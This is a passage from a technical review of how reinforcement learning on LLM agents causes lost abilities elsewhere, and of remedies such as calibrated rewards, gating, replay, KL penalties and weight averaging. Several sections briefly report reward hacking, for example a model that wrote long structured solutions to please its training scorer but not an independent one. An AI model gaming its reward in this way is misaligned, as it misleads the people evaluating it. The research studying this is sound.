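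If an ability is suppressed rather than lost, it should be recoverable. One check is to sample many answers to each question. Shen and colleagues, for example, tracked during RL whether models solved problems within 1, 8, 64 and 128 attempts. If a trained agent does worse than its starting checkpoint on one attempt but equally well within 64, it probably still has the ability. This check works poorly for multiple-choice questions, since 64 guesses will nearly always include the right option.

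The developer can also give the trained agent the first words or the first search from one of the starting checkpoint's successful attempts and let it continue. Barzdukas and colleagues started their model's responses with one name or the other and confirmed that it had learned both behaviours. The developer can also retrain the agent briefly on the old task, though this takes more work. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a little retraining can revive forgotten abilities, so fast recovery suggests that the ability was suppressed, though a related skill could also be quick to relearn.

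### Training past the useful point

A training run can produce a good checkpoint and then get worse. Once the model has learned most of what transfers to other tasks, further training may mainly teach it patterns specific to the training set. Its entropy often falls, and the reward may keep rising while scores on other tasks stay flat or decline.

In the theory-of-mind experiments, accuracy rose throughout on the training datasets but stayed flat on others. This shows that the extra training brought no wider benefit, but not that it did harm. Results from earlier sections are clearer evidence of harm. The second half of Hu and colleagues' mathematics run increased the tax more than the gain, and Zhu and colleagues' 8B travel agent lost planning skills between 2,000 and 3,000 steps.

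Falling entropy can be a misleading warning sign. Wu and colleagues published entropy curves for their 3B agents trained on different sets of requests. With 1,000 mixed requests, entropy fell gradually. With 500, it collapsed early, and training on hard requests alone was very unstable. Both of those agents still scored within 1.4 points of the 1,000-request agent on search questions.

A dense reward is more likely than a pass mark to overtrain a model in the same number of steps. With a pass mark, fewer groups produce updates as the model learns the easy requests and keeps failing the hardest. Partial credit keeps producing updates from those hard requests even if the model never solves them, so the total reward can rise while the share of valid plans stays the same.

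A developer can check for overtraining by plotting training reward, entropy, OOD scores and the success rate on held-out tasks of the type used in training for every saved checkpoint. If the OOD score peaks early and then falls while held-out success barely changes, overtraining is the likely cause. The held-out set must be large enough to show a plateau. At a 60% success rate, the 180 validation requests that Wu and colleagues used give a margin of error of about ±7 points, so their choice of checkpoint could easily have depended on chance.

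### Which checks to run first

It makes the most sense to start with checks that need only saved files, then move on to those that need new answers or training. This table applies that order to the 7B travel agents.

| Check | Main cause tested | Available for the 7B agents | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count failure types and rescore tolerantly | Format and stopping | Final scores under strict rules | Failure counts and individual answers |
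| Plot the training logs | Overtraining | Success on training requests under each reward | Entropy for each reward |
| Correct the prompt and add examples | Format and stopping | The full search prompt | Scores with a corrected prompt |
| Measure KL and OOD scores at each checkpoint | Drift and overtraining | One set of OOD scores per reward | KL, and OOD scores from other checkpoints |
| Compare transcripts and exchange search results | Strategy | Example travel transcripts | Search transcripts |
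| Sample repeatedly and supply opening steps | Selection | Average scores on each test | Repeated answers to each question |
| Retrain briefly on search questions | Selection | Nothing | A retraining run |

The search prompt is an obvious place to start. Researchers could replace the leftover word "itinerary" with "answer" and rerun the SFT checkpoint and the four RL agents without any training. The SUM agent is publicly available, so others could already test whether the wording affects its score, but they would need the SFT checkpoint to measure the tax.

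If the SUM agent had learned to stop searching too soon, its scores should have fallen most on questions that require several facts. In the published scores, only Bamboogle fits that pattern, so a general habit of stopping early probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

Drift is harder to judge, partly because there are no KL measurements for either model size. If larger gains required larger changes to the model, drift would explain why the best 7B planners lost the most on search, but it would not explain the 3B results. If most of the 7B loss remained with a corrected prompt and tolerant scoring, the most informative next step would be to compare the SUM and MACRO agents at equal KL, using checkpoints from throughout each run.

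## Changing the reward to reduce the loss

Dense rewards help most when a model rarely succeeds, so researchers have tried to keep that early help while limiting what else the model learns from them. Five recent methods calibrate the credit given for each step, restrict when that credit counts, or tie it to the final result. None has scores on unrelated tasks from both before and after training, so their effect on the alignment tax is unknown. Such out-of-distribution (OOD) scores exist only for the two simplest changes, which are crediting whole categories of rules and moving from dense to sparse rewards during training.

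### Calibrating the credit for each turn

A developer who rewards individual turns must decide how much each kind of turn is worth, and a sensible guess can do harm. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the airline tasks of Tau-Bench, the customer-service benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used as an OOD test. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes bookings. It succeeds if the database ends in the correct state.

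Their first per-turn reward gave full credit for tool calls that matched a reference solution and a little for any lookup. A 30-billion-parameter model that passed 58% of the airline tests before RL passed 54% after training with this reward, and 68% after training with a pass mark. Both runs used a variant of GRPO that gives turn $k$ of rollout $i$ its own advantage:

$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} A^{I}_{i,l} + A^{O}_i$$

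Here $K$ is the number of turns, $A^I_{i,l}$ compares the reward for turn $l$ with the rewards for the same turn in the other rollouts, and $A^O_i$ is the advantage for the final outcome. In failed rollouts, a lookup gained only about 0.05 from its own reward and lost about 0.87 from the failure. Training therefore discouraged the lookups that the reward was meant to encourage.

That conflict explains little of the 14-point gap, since a pass mark also penalises every turn of a failed rollout. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 5% of the gap to the conflict, 25% to updates on turns that do not distinguish success from failure, and 70% to the learning rate, which was three times higher in the sparse run. By that estimate, only about four of the 14 points are related to density. Ordinary GRPO with a pass mark also ended at 54%, so a sparse reward did not guarantee a good result.

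Their remedy, iterative reward calibration, sets the rewards from data. They sorted the turns of 5,952 rollouts into types and measured the correlation $\rho_c$ between the presence of type $c$ and success. The new reward is

$$r_c = \begin{cases} \alpha\rho_c & \text{if } |\rho_c| > \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\delta$ is a threshold. They then check that the resulting advantages point in the intended direction, and repeat the process two or three times.

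| Type of turn | First reward | Frequency in passing and failing rollouts (%) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference call | 1.0 | 68.4 and 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Lookup | 0.3 | 50.1 and 50.0 | 0 |
| Database change not in the reference | 0.1 | 1.0 and 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Error | −0.1 | 12.0 and 88.0 | −0.1 |

They also reduced the weight of the outcome advantage to 0.3 and discounted later rewards by 10% per turn. Finally, they improved the code that compares tool calls, which removed 23.5% of its false matches.

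With these changes, the 30B model passed 69.5% of the tests. Calibration evidently fixed the first dense reward, but the model scored only 1.5 points higher than with the pass mark, a difference of three of the 200 test conversations. A 4B model started at 63.8% and reached 64.6% with the pass mark and 66.7% with calibrated rewards. However, 66.7% was the top of a range that began at 59.1%, and a calibrated run with a higher learning rate scored 62.0%, below the starting checkpoint.

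The airline-trained 4B model also passed 77.4% of retail tasks and 32.0% of telecom tasks. Neither figure can show a tax or a gain, because there are no scores for the starting checkpoint or the sparse-reward agent in those domains. The results table also labels retail as a training domain, which contradicts the text.

Calibration would probably change little for a travel-planning agent. A valid plan must satisfy every rule in the partial-credit reward, so each rule is relevant to success, while an extra lookup may not be. Calibration also needs a fair number of successes to estimate the correlations, and a weak model will not produce enough of them.

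### Making the final check decisive

Credit for individual steps can add up to more than the reward for finishing the task. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes an iPhone agent that earned 1 point for each approved step, up to 30, and 10 points for finishing the task. A rollout that failed after 15 approved steps would earn 15 points, while one that succeeded after four would earn 14. The SUM reward for travel planning avoids this problem because only a fully valid plan earns the maximum.

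Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use step scores only when the final check cannot separate the rollouts. If some rollouts succeed and others fail, training is ordinary GRPO with a pass mark. If all of them fail, a process reward model, which is a network trained to judge reasoning steps, scores each step. Step $j$ of rollout $i$ then receives the sum of its own score and all later ones, which the algorithm normalises across every step in the group:

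$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

$S_i$ is the number of steps in the rollout, and $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sums.

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, use step scores in every group but shift them up or down according to the outcome. Their step scores $r$ lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome $R$ is +1 for success and −1 for failure, apart from a penalty for long responses. Each token in a step receives

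$$A = \frac{r - 0.5}{0.289} + (R - \bar{R})$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean outcome. The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

Consider a failed travel rollout with three steps: a good flight search, a good hotel search and a booking that exceeds the budget. The table shows the advantage of each step when two of the eight rollouts in the group succeed and when none do. (For VeriGate, it assumes that the sums in the group have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6.)

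| | Flight search | Hotel search | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Two succeed: GRPO and VeriGate | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Two succeed: PRPO | +0.88 | +0.54 | −1.54 |
| None succeed: GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None succeed: VeriGate | +1.50 | 0 | −1.33 |
| None succeed: PRPO | +1.38 | +1.04 | −1.04 |

In PRPO, the outcome adjusts the step scores but does not replace them. The two good searches have positive advantages even though the plan failed and some other rollouts succeeded. If all seven other rollouts had succeeded, the shift would have been −1.75 and all three steps would have had negative advantages.

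When step scores are never negative, VeriGate's sums favor earlier steps. If every rollout had three steps that each scored 0.5, the sums would be 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and the advantages +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training would reinforce the first step of each rollout and discourage the last, although they were equally good. Longer rollouts also accumulate larger sums, which could encourage an agent to take more steps.

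Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum in a group, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. This invariance removes one way for a model to exploit the scorer. But if a model learns a habit that raises every step score by 0.1, the sums for early steps rise more than those for late steps, so the proof does not cover this case.

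The experiments used mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 24.8% across six tests after ordinary GRPO, 27.8% with VeriGate, and 21.7% with VeriGate's step credit but no gate. For the 7B model, VeriGate raised the average from 42.0% to 43.6%. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. More than two-thirds of the 1.5B model's three-point gain comes from one small competition test.

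The evidence for the gate itself is stronger. Training the 1.5B model only on the product of each rollout's step scores gave an average of 10.0%. With the gate, the same kind of score gave 26.7%. The ungated model had learned to write long, highly structured solutions that scored well with the process reward model used in training but not with a second, independent one. On hard problems, where both models solved fewer than 2%, the ungated model scored 0.51 with the training scorer and 0.03 with the independent one, while VeriGate's model scored 0.20 and 0.14.

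A developer could apply the same gate to a travel agent by using SUM in groups without a valid plan and the pass mark in all others, though nobody has tested this version. As the model improved, more requests would switch from partial credit to the pass mark, without the developer having to set a schedule. But GRPO magnifies small differences between failed plans in groups without a success, so the gate would leave the riskiest updates in place.

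PRPO has less evidence behind it. It raised accuracy on the MATH test from 61.2% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 69.8% to 72.0% for the 7B model. When Ding and colleagues trained a 7B model on step scores alone, its responses shrank to short, meaningless strings. PRPO's accuracy also depends on where it divides a response into steps. It normally cuts where the model is most uncertain about the next token, and accuracy fell to 29.8% with evenly spaced cuts and 2.4% with random ones. Tool calls would give a travel agent more natural places to cut, but Ding and colleagues tested only mathematics.

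### Deriving step credit from past successes

Step credit does not have to come from a separately trained judge. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, compare the agent's own successful and failed attempts. If it often took action $a$ in state $s$ during successes but rarely during failures, that action earns extra reward:

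$$r_h(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\left(\log\frac{\hat{w}^+_h(s,a)}{\hat{w}^-_h(s,a)}\right)$$

The outcome reward $r^{\text{out}}$ is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. The two $\hat{w}$ terms are the frequencies of the state and action at step $h$ among successes and among failures. $\lambda$ sets the weight, and clipping keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. An action found in 30% of successes and 10% of failures would receive $\lambda \log 3$, or about $1.1\lambda$, if $\beta$ is larger than 1.1.

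Counting works only when states recur, so for camera images Tsao and colleagues train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability $f$ that a state and action came from a successful attempt. When the two kinds of attempt have equal weight, $f/(1-f)$ estimates the ratio of frequencies. Training alternates between improving the agent and updating the discriminator with new attempts.

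They prove that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the chance of success, provided that each action always has the same result and the frequencies come from exact counts. If an attempt fails although success was possible at the start, the agent must at some step have taken an action that made success impossible. No successful attempt can contain that action in that state at that step, so it earns the minimum extra reward, $-\lambda\beta$, as does every later action. Continuing to success instead would have earned at least as much extra reward at each step, plus 1 for the outcome, so failing is never optimal when success is possible.

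The proof does not guarantee that behaviour on other tasks stays the same. It covers only the best policies, and training usually stops well before reaching one. Many policies can also be equally successful on the training task but behave differently elsewhere, and this reward favours those that resemble earlier successes. If an agent's first valid travel plans involved few searches, the reward could strengthen a habit of searching little, even if agents that searched more planned trips equally well. The proof also does not account for how updates for one task affect the same model on others.

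All the experiments tested robots on the tasks they were trained on. On four simulated tasks, a pretrained robot model reached 90% success in roughly half as many steps as with the outcome reward alone, and on three real tasks a robot arm exceeded 80% success. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, which almost never repeats, so a developer would need the discriminator and would lose the exact guarantee. Tsao and colleagues leave language models to future work.

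### Using a teacher only to scale the update

Several teams found large losses with on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher sees the solution. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report that this method accidentally trained their model to mention a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. These mentions became more frequent over 100 training steps, while validation accuracy peaked within the first 20 steps and then fell.

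They explain this with an identity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-distillation}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ideal}} + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

The last term measures how much the teacher's next token $Y_t$ depends on the solution $R$, given the problem $X$ and the text so far. Training cannot remove this term because the student cannot see $R$. At best, the student can match the teacher's average behaviour over all the solutions the teacher might have seen. But each update pushes the student towards one particular solution, and these pushes need not cancel out over a training run.

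Their alternative, RLSD, lets the pass mark decide whether to reinforce or discourage a rollout and uses the teacher only to vary the amount. If $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the probabilities of a token with and without the solution in the prompt, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = A\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t,\ 0.8,\ 1.2)\big], \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{P_T}{P_S}\right)^{\text{sign}(A)}$$

where $A$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage. Suppose that seeing the solution doubles a token's probability and that $\lambda = 0.5$. In a successful rollout, an advantage of +1.73 becomes +1.90. In a failed one, −0.58 becomes −0.52. The sign never changes. If every rollout fails, $A$ is zero, so RLSD cannot supply the early signal that partial credit provides.

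Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, averaged 51.5% on five reasoning benchmarks before training. It reached 53.9% with GRPO, between 52.5% and 52.7% with two forms of self-distillation, and 56.2% with RLSD. RLSD's lead over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small intervention. Yang and colleagues start $\lambda$ at 0.5 and reduce it to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, so the teacher changes an advantage by at most 10%, and the last 150 steps are ordinary GRPO. Without repeated runs, chance could account for part of the lead. The benchmarks cover several subjects but all test reasoning about images and text, so they provide little evidence about losses on other kinds of tasks.

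### The two simplest changes

Wu and colleagues tested two methods on search questions. MACRO assigns credit to whole categories, and CURRICULUM moves from dense to sparse rewards. Neither needs a teacher, process reward model or discriminator.

| Method | Can learn when every rollout fails | Evidence outside the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated turn rewards | Yes | Retail and telecom scores, with no baseline |
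| VeriGate | Yes | None outside mathematics |
| PRPO | Yes | None outside mathematics |
| Success visitation matching | Yes | None; robots only |
| RLSD | No | None outside image-and-text reasoning |
| MACRO | If some rollouts complete a category | Search score rose 1.0 point at 7B; SUM's fell 5.2 |
| CURRICULUM | Until the final stage | Search score fell 0.8 points at 7B |

MACRO has the best OOD results, but these come from one run at each of three model sizes, and MACRO was unreliable for the 8B model that had no SFT on travel plans. The evidence for CURRICULUM is weaker because its search results were inconsistent across model sizes, and Zhu and colleagues found no measurable benefit from staging alone, even on travel planning.

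A schedule also cannot undo what the model learned in the dense stage. *RSPO* (2026) separates the two rewards more strictly, using dense rewards to guide the collection of some rollouts and the task outcome to update the final model. That would keep differences in dense reward between failed attempts out of the final updates, although the dense reward could still influence which successes the model trains on. The experiments covered simulated household tasks and online shopping.

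### Choosing by starting success rate

The ranges below are a rough guide to choosing a reward based on the model's success rate before RL. They combine the travel-planning results with calculations that assume groups of eight independent rollouts, each equally likely to succeed.

| Success before RL | Groups with no success | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Over 92% | SFT on successful examples; if there are none, credit for each rule, then a switch to a sparser reward |
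| 1% to 10% | 43% to 92% | MACRO if the model sometimes completes each category; otherwise SUM only in groups with no success |
| 10% to 50% | 0.4% to 43% | MACRO and the pass mark, compared on OOD tests |
| Over 50% | Under 0.4% | The pass mark |

Before choosing, a developer should sample eight rollouts for each of a few hundred training prompts and count the groups with no success, because the table's figures are too low when prompts differ in difficulty. The same rollouts show how often the model completes each category, which matters for MACRO.

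A run with a pass/fail reward is worth including even when the model rarely succeeds before RL, since some of the agents trained on the travel task learned from one under that condition. If it works, the developer avoids the risk of rewarding the wrong details and has a sparse baseline for later comparisons.

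## Changing the data and the training to reduce the loss

A developer can keep a reward that works and still change what the agent trains on, how far training moves it from its starting checkpoint, and which checkpoint to deploy. Changing the training data has the best evidence. Nearly all the experiments used pass/fail rewards or no RL, and none tested a remedy with both a sparse and a dense version of the same reward, so any benefit for an agent like the 7B travel planner trained with SUM is an inference.

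### Adding clutter and keeping the reasoning

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of four text environments and tested it on the others. The agent does household chores in ALFWorld, carries out laboratory experiments in SciWorld, finds a product that fits a request in WebShop, and solves a puzzle by pushing a box across a grid in Sokoban. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.1 for an invalid action, so it was sparse apart from the small penalty. Each run lasted 150 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.01, and the scores are averages over four late checkpoints from each of three runs.

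The researchers used two starting checkpoints. The first had 20 steps of RL on WebShop, because the untuned model almost never succeeded there. The second had an SFT warm-up on expert SciWorld demonstrations and on the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. This table shows the in-domain gain and the alignment tax, averaged over the other environments, for ordinary training and two variations.

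| Start and training environment | Gain | Tax | Gain, added detail | Tax, added detail | Gain, no thinking | Tax, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up, ALFWorld | 47.2 | 8.9 | 47.7 | 6.0 | 51.2 | 19.3 |
| No warm-up, WebShop | 23.6 | 7.4 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 6.2 |
| No warm-up, Sokoban | 36.0 | 12.4 | 36.7 | 7.1 | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Warm-up, ALFWorld | 60.6 | 6.7 | 56.6 | 5.5 | 51.3 | – |
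| Warm-up, WebShop | 28.7 | 4.7 | 27.7 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| Warm-up, Sokoban | 35.7 | 3.7 | 37.4 | 2.5 | 60.7 | 11.8 |
| Warm-up, SciWorld | 20.2 | 2.2 | – | – | 17.5 | 7.2 |

(Percentage points, calculated from the individual scores. A dash marks a combination without a full set of scores. The rows without warm-up leave out SciWorld, where that checkpoint almost never succeeded.)

Ordinary training reduced performance outside the training task in all seven cases, even with a sparse reward and a KL penalty. Among the agents with the warm-up, the drop was largest after training on ALFWorld and smallest after training on SciWorld. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to how much text the agent must read at each step and how long its plans must be. ALFWorld's descriptions average 1,572 characters, compared with about 2,900 to 3,100 in the other three environments. But with only four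 environments, many other properties could produce the same ranking.

Their test of the first explanation is more convincing. In half of the training attempts, they added text unrelated to the agent's goal to its observations. A household scene might mention that a wall is blue, or include a monitor that displays a random shopping page. The task, the available actions and the reward stayed the same. The extra detail reduced the tax in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.3 points. It usually reduced the in-domain gain only slightly, though the ALFWorld agent with the warm-up gained four points less. Liu and colleagues suggest increasing the amount of text until the in-domain score drops noticeably, since too little has no effect and too much makes the task hard to learn.

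A developer training a travel agent could add irrelevant remarks to the search results. Those results already list many unsuitable flights and hotels, so the benefit might be smaller than in ALFWorld.

The last two columns show the results for agents that had to act without reasoning first. The tax rose in five of the six cases with full scores, by as much as 10 points. After the warm-up and training on ALFWorld, the agent that reasoned succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks, compared with 1.0% for the agent that didn't. Removing reasoning improved in-domain performance in some cases and hurt it in others. With the warm-up, Sokoban training produced a gain of 60.7 points without reasoning and 35.7 with it, which suggests that an agent can learn a puzzle's patterns without learning anything it can use elsewhere.

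The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers turned off reasoning in both training and testing. Some of the lower scores may come from answering new tasks without reasoning, which would have hurt the starting checkpoint too. Testing that checkpoint without reasoning would separate the two effects. Wu and colleagues' travel agents already reason before each tool call, so this result is mainly a reason not to remove that step to save tokens.

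### What an SFT warm-up protects

The two starting checkpoints also show how earlier SFT affects later losses. The table gives the change in success rate during RL, in percentage points.

| RL on | Tested on | In the warm-up data? | No warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | −5.3 | −1.9 |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | −19.2 | −7.8 |
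| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | −15.0 | −4.9 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | +1.5 | −4.3 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | +0.3 | −5.1 |

The warm-up reduced the performance loss in the environments it covered but increased it in Sokoban, which it left out. The size of the benefit in the third row is uncertain because final scores in another of the paper's tables would reduce it from 11 points to three.

The WebShop results may also help explain why the 7B travel agent got worse at search questions. The model without the warm-up had only just learned to shop, in 20 steps of RL, and it lost more than half of that skill when it was then trained on ALFWorld or Sokoban. This fits the idea that recently learned abilities are easy to disturb. But the model with the warm-up had also been trained on shopping shortly before RL, and it lost much less, so the kind of training seems to matter too.

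Wu and colleagues used only travel transcripts for SFT, so adding some transcripts of search questions might protect the model's search skill during RL. These transcripts need not come from an expert; Liu and colleagues used the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop, including the failures. However, the developer has to guess which abilities to cover, and has to repeat both SFT and RL to check the guess.

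### Mixing in other tasks during RL

Replay means continuing to train on old material while learning something new. InstructGPT's pretraining mix was an early example. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied replay to models that read images and text, using a method called RECAP. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems and on two general tasks, locating objects and reading text in images. RECAP treats each training signal, such as correct answers, correct format or accurate location, as a separate objective with its own weight.

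RECAP adjusts the weights during training. For objective $k$, let $\mu_k$ be its average loss over the latest window of steps, $\tilde{\mu}_k$ the average over the window before, and $\sigma_k$ its variability over both. Then

$$c_k = \frac{\tilde{\mu}_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad i_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k + \tilde{\mu}_k}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{K\exp\big((c_k+i_k)/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((c_j+i_j)/T\big)}$$

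where $K$ is the number of objectives and $T$ is set to 5. The first quantity is above 1 while the loss is still falling and close to 1 once it levels off, and the second is large when the loss fluctuates. Objectives that are still improving or unstable therefore get more weight than those that have settled. The format reward settled within about 50 steps, so its weight dropped early.

| Test | Before RL | Reasoning only | With replay | Replay and KL | RECAP |
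|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (outlining objects) | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 67.2 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
| MMMU-Pro (reasoning) | 25.6 | 33.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 34.2 |
| MathVerse (reasoning) | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 34.0 | 40.8 |

Training on reasoning alone lowered the LISA score by 7.6 points. Replay with equal weights avoided that drop, but it scored 2.0 points lower on MMMU-Pro and 4.7 lower on MathVerse than training on reasoning alone, because reasoning problems made up less of the training. RECAP avoided the LISA drop and kept the full reasoning gain.

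The case for replay is stronger than that for reweighting. With $T = 5$, the weights differ very little. Late in training, the most unstable objective had an $i_k$ of about 0.3 and the settled ones had about zero, so it got only 6% more weight than they did. Even an objective whose loss had just fallen to a third of its previous level would get about 1.5 times the weight of a settled one. It is surprising that such small changes would add 4.7 points on MathVerse. Phan and colleagues give one result per method, so chance may explain part of the lead.

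Reweighting adds almost no computation, but replay uses part of every batch and mainly protects the skills the developer thinks to include. LISA tests much the same skill as the object-location data in the mix. If a developer trained a travel agent on search questions too, search would no longer be an OOD task, and the developer would need other tests to measure the tax.

### Replaying the model's own successes

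Shen and colleagues use replay to reduce losses within the training task itself. These losses occur even with a fixed set of prompts, because the model's changing abilities determine which prompts produce updates. To test this explanation, they collected the successful solutions from RL runs and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. Shuffling reduced the unrecovered loss in all six comparisons. For a Llama model trained on programming, the unrecovered loss fell from 12.4 points to 4.3, and final accuracy rose from 53.2% to 57.0%.

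Shen and colleagues store successful solutions as the model produces them, because a developer can't shuffle solutions that don't exist yet. At each training step, they add an SFT term on stored solutions, with a weight of 0.1 relative to the usual GRPO objective. Replay favours prompts that the model rarely solved when it last tried them, and a replayed prompt is less likely to come up again for one pass through the data.

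With Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, replay cut the unrecovered loss from 17.5 points to 4.5. Peaks on individual problems were also lower, but final accuracy still rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. On number puzzles in which letters stand for digits, accuracy was 58.6% after replay, compared with 31.8% after ordinary RL, in which the model had stopped learning early. Replay was slightly worse in one of the eight settings, where accuracy fell from 60.5% to 59.6%. The stored solutions need no new rollouts, so replay adds only one training batch per step.

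ReMind addresses the same kind of forgetting by having the model retry problems it has already mastered. Neither method is designed to reduce the alignment tax. Replaying successful itineraries would help a travel-planning model keep its planning skill, but it could also strengthen habits that hurt its search answers. A developer using partial credit would have to decide what counts as a success, since storing near misses would teach the model to repeat them.

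### What a KL penalty costs

A KL penalty protects the starting checkpoint's mistakes along with its abilities. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the effect for a pass/fail reward. If the starting model succeeds with probability $q$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best achievable success rate under the usual form of the penalty is

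$$Z^* = \sigma\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{1}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

For a model that starts at 20%, the limit is 40% with $\beta = 1$ and 65% with $\beta = 0.5$, but above 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. Common settings are 0.04 or lower, so in theory they sacrifice almost nothing by the end of training. (GRPO rescales the rewards, so the correspondence is only approximate.)

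Developers who drop the penalty to encourage exploration also save the memory and computation needed to run a frozen copy of the starting model on every rollout. They seem to lose little in-domain performance. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), Qwen3-1.7B averaged 53.4% on five benchmarks after GRPO with the penalty and 54.0% without it. A strong penalty can limit how much the model improves. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), theorem-proving models had become less likely to find a proof when given many attempts. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.1 prevented that decline, but the models then improved little on the starting model.

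The evidence that the penalty protects other abilities is mixed. When Phan and colleagues added a KL term with a weight of 0.01 to ordinary replay, the LISA score did not improve and both reasoning scores fell by about two points, though text reading improved by 1.5. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports that a model trained on a sequence of tasks without the penalty forgot no more than one trained with it, but its later training became unstable. In *Where to Look* (2026), an agent that searches for a given viewpoint had a success rate of 24.8% after SFT. Single-turn GRPO lowered this to 15.0% with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and to 9.4% with 0.01, so the stronger penalty reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

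The results may be mixed partly because developers usually compute the penalty on training prompts. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen models on mathematics by several methods and measured how much their predictions changed on mathematics and on seven general tests. Changes on the general tests were more consistently associated with forgetting than changes on mathematics were. That would also help explain why Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between KL on the new task and forgetting. A penalty computed on general prompts should then prevent more forgetting than one computed on travel requests.

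The researchers tested something close to this in the work on plasticity-preserving KL penalties. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, and compared several penalties during the chat stage. The table shows the percentage of the loss in mathematics performance that each penalty prevented, and the model's chat gain as a percentage of the gain without a penalty. A model trained without a penalty would score 0 and 100.

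| Penalty | 0.6B: maths kept | 0.6B: chat learned | 1.7B: maths kept | 1.7B: chat learned | 4B: maths kept | 4B: chat learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 | 85 | 26 | 102 | −340 | 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 | 93 | 73 | 98 | 45 | 102 |
| CoKL | 72 | 101 | 75 | 101 | 46 | 104 |

With reverse KL, the usual form, the mathematics loss at 4B was more than four times as large as with no penalty. Forward KL is computed on the starting model's outputs. CoKL, the researchers' own method, compares only the two models' correct answers, so training can still remove the wrong ones.

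Most of CoKL's benefit comes from replay, the first of its two terms, which trains on correct answers from the starting model. The second term corrects for the overall success rate. At 1.7B, removing the first term cut the mathematics score in the table from 75 to 4, while removing the second cut it only to 73. The chat reward was a graded score from a reward model, so researchers have tried this remedy with a reward more detailed than pass or fail, but they did not compare that graded reward with a sparse chat reward.

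A developer who trains the starting checkpoint can also prepare it for later changes. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO so that the model keeps a high reward after small shifts in its behaviour, measured by KL divergence. Models trained this way lost less of their safety behaviour in later fine-tuning, and the method needs no extra computation. It does not help developers who start from a finished model.

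### Averaging the weights

If training moved the model too far, a developer can move it part of the way back. With $\theta_0$ as the starting checkpoint's weights and $\theta_{\text{RL}}$ as the trained agent's, the averaged model is

$$\theta_\lambda = \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_{\text{RL}} - \theta_0)$$

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.20 to 0.28, averaging with $\lambda = 0.5$ sets it to 0.24. In 2023, Yong Lin and colleagues compared simple averaging with other remedies in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* and found that it gave the best trade-off.

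The 7B travel agent shows what averaging would have to achieve. Its SFT checkpoint scored 19.7% on travel and 41.9% on search, and the agent trained with SUM scored 62.8% and 36.7%. If both scores changed in proportion to $\lambda$, the halfway model would score

$$\text{travel: } \frac{19.7+62.8}{2} \approx 41.3, \qquad \text{search: } \frac{41.9+36.7}{2} = 39.3$$

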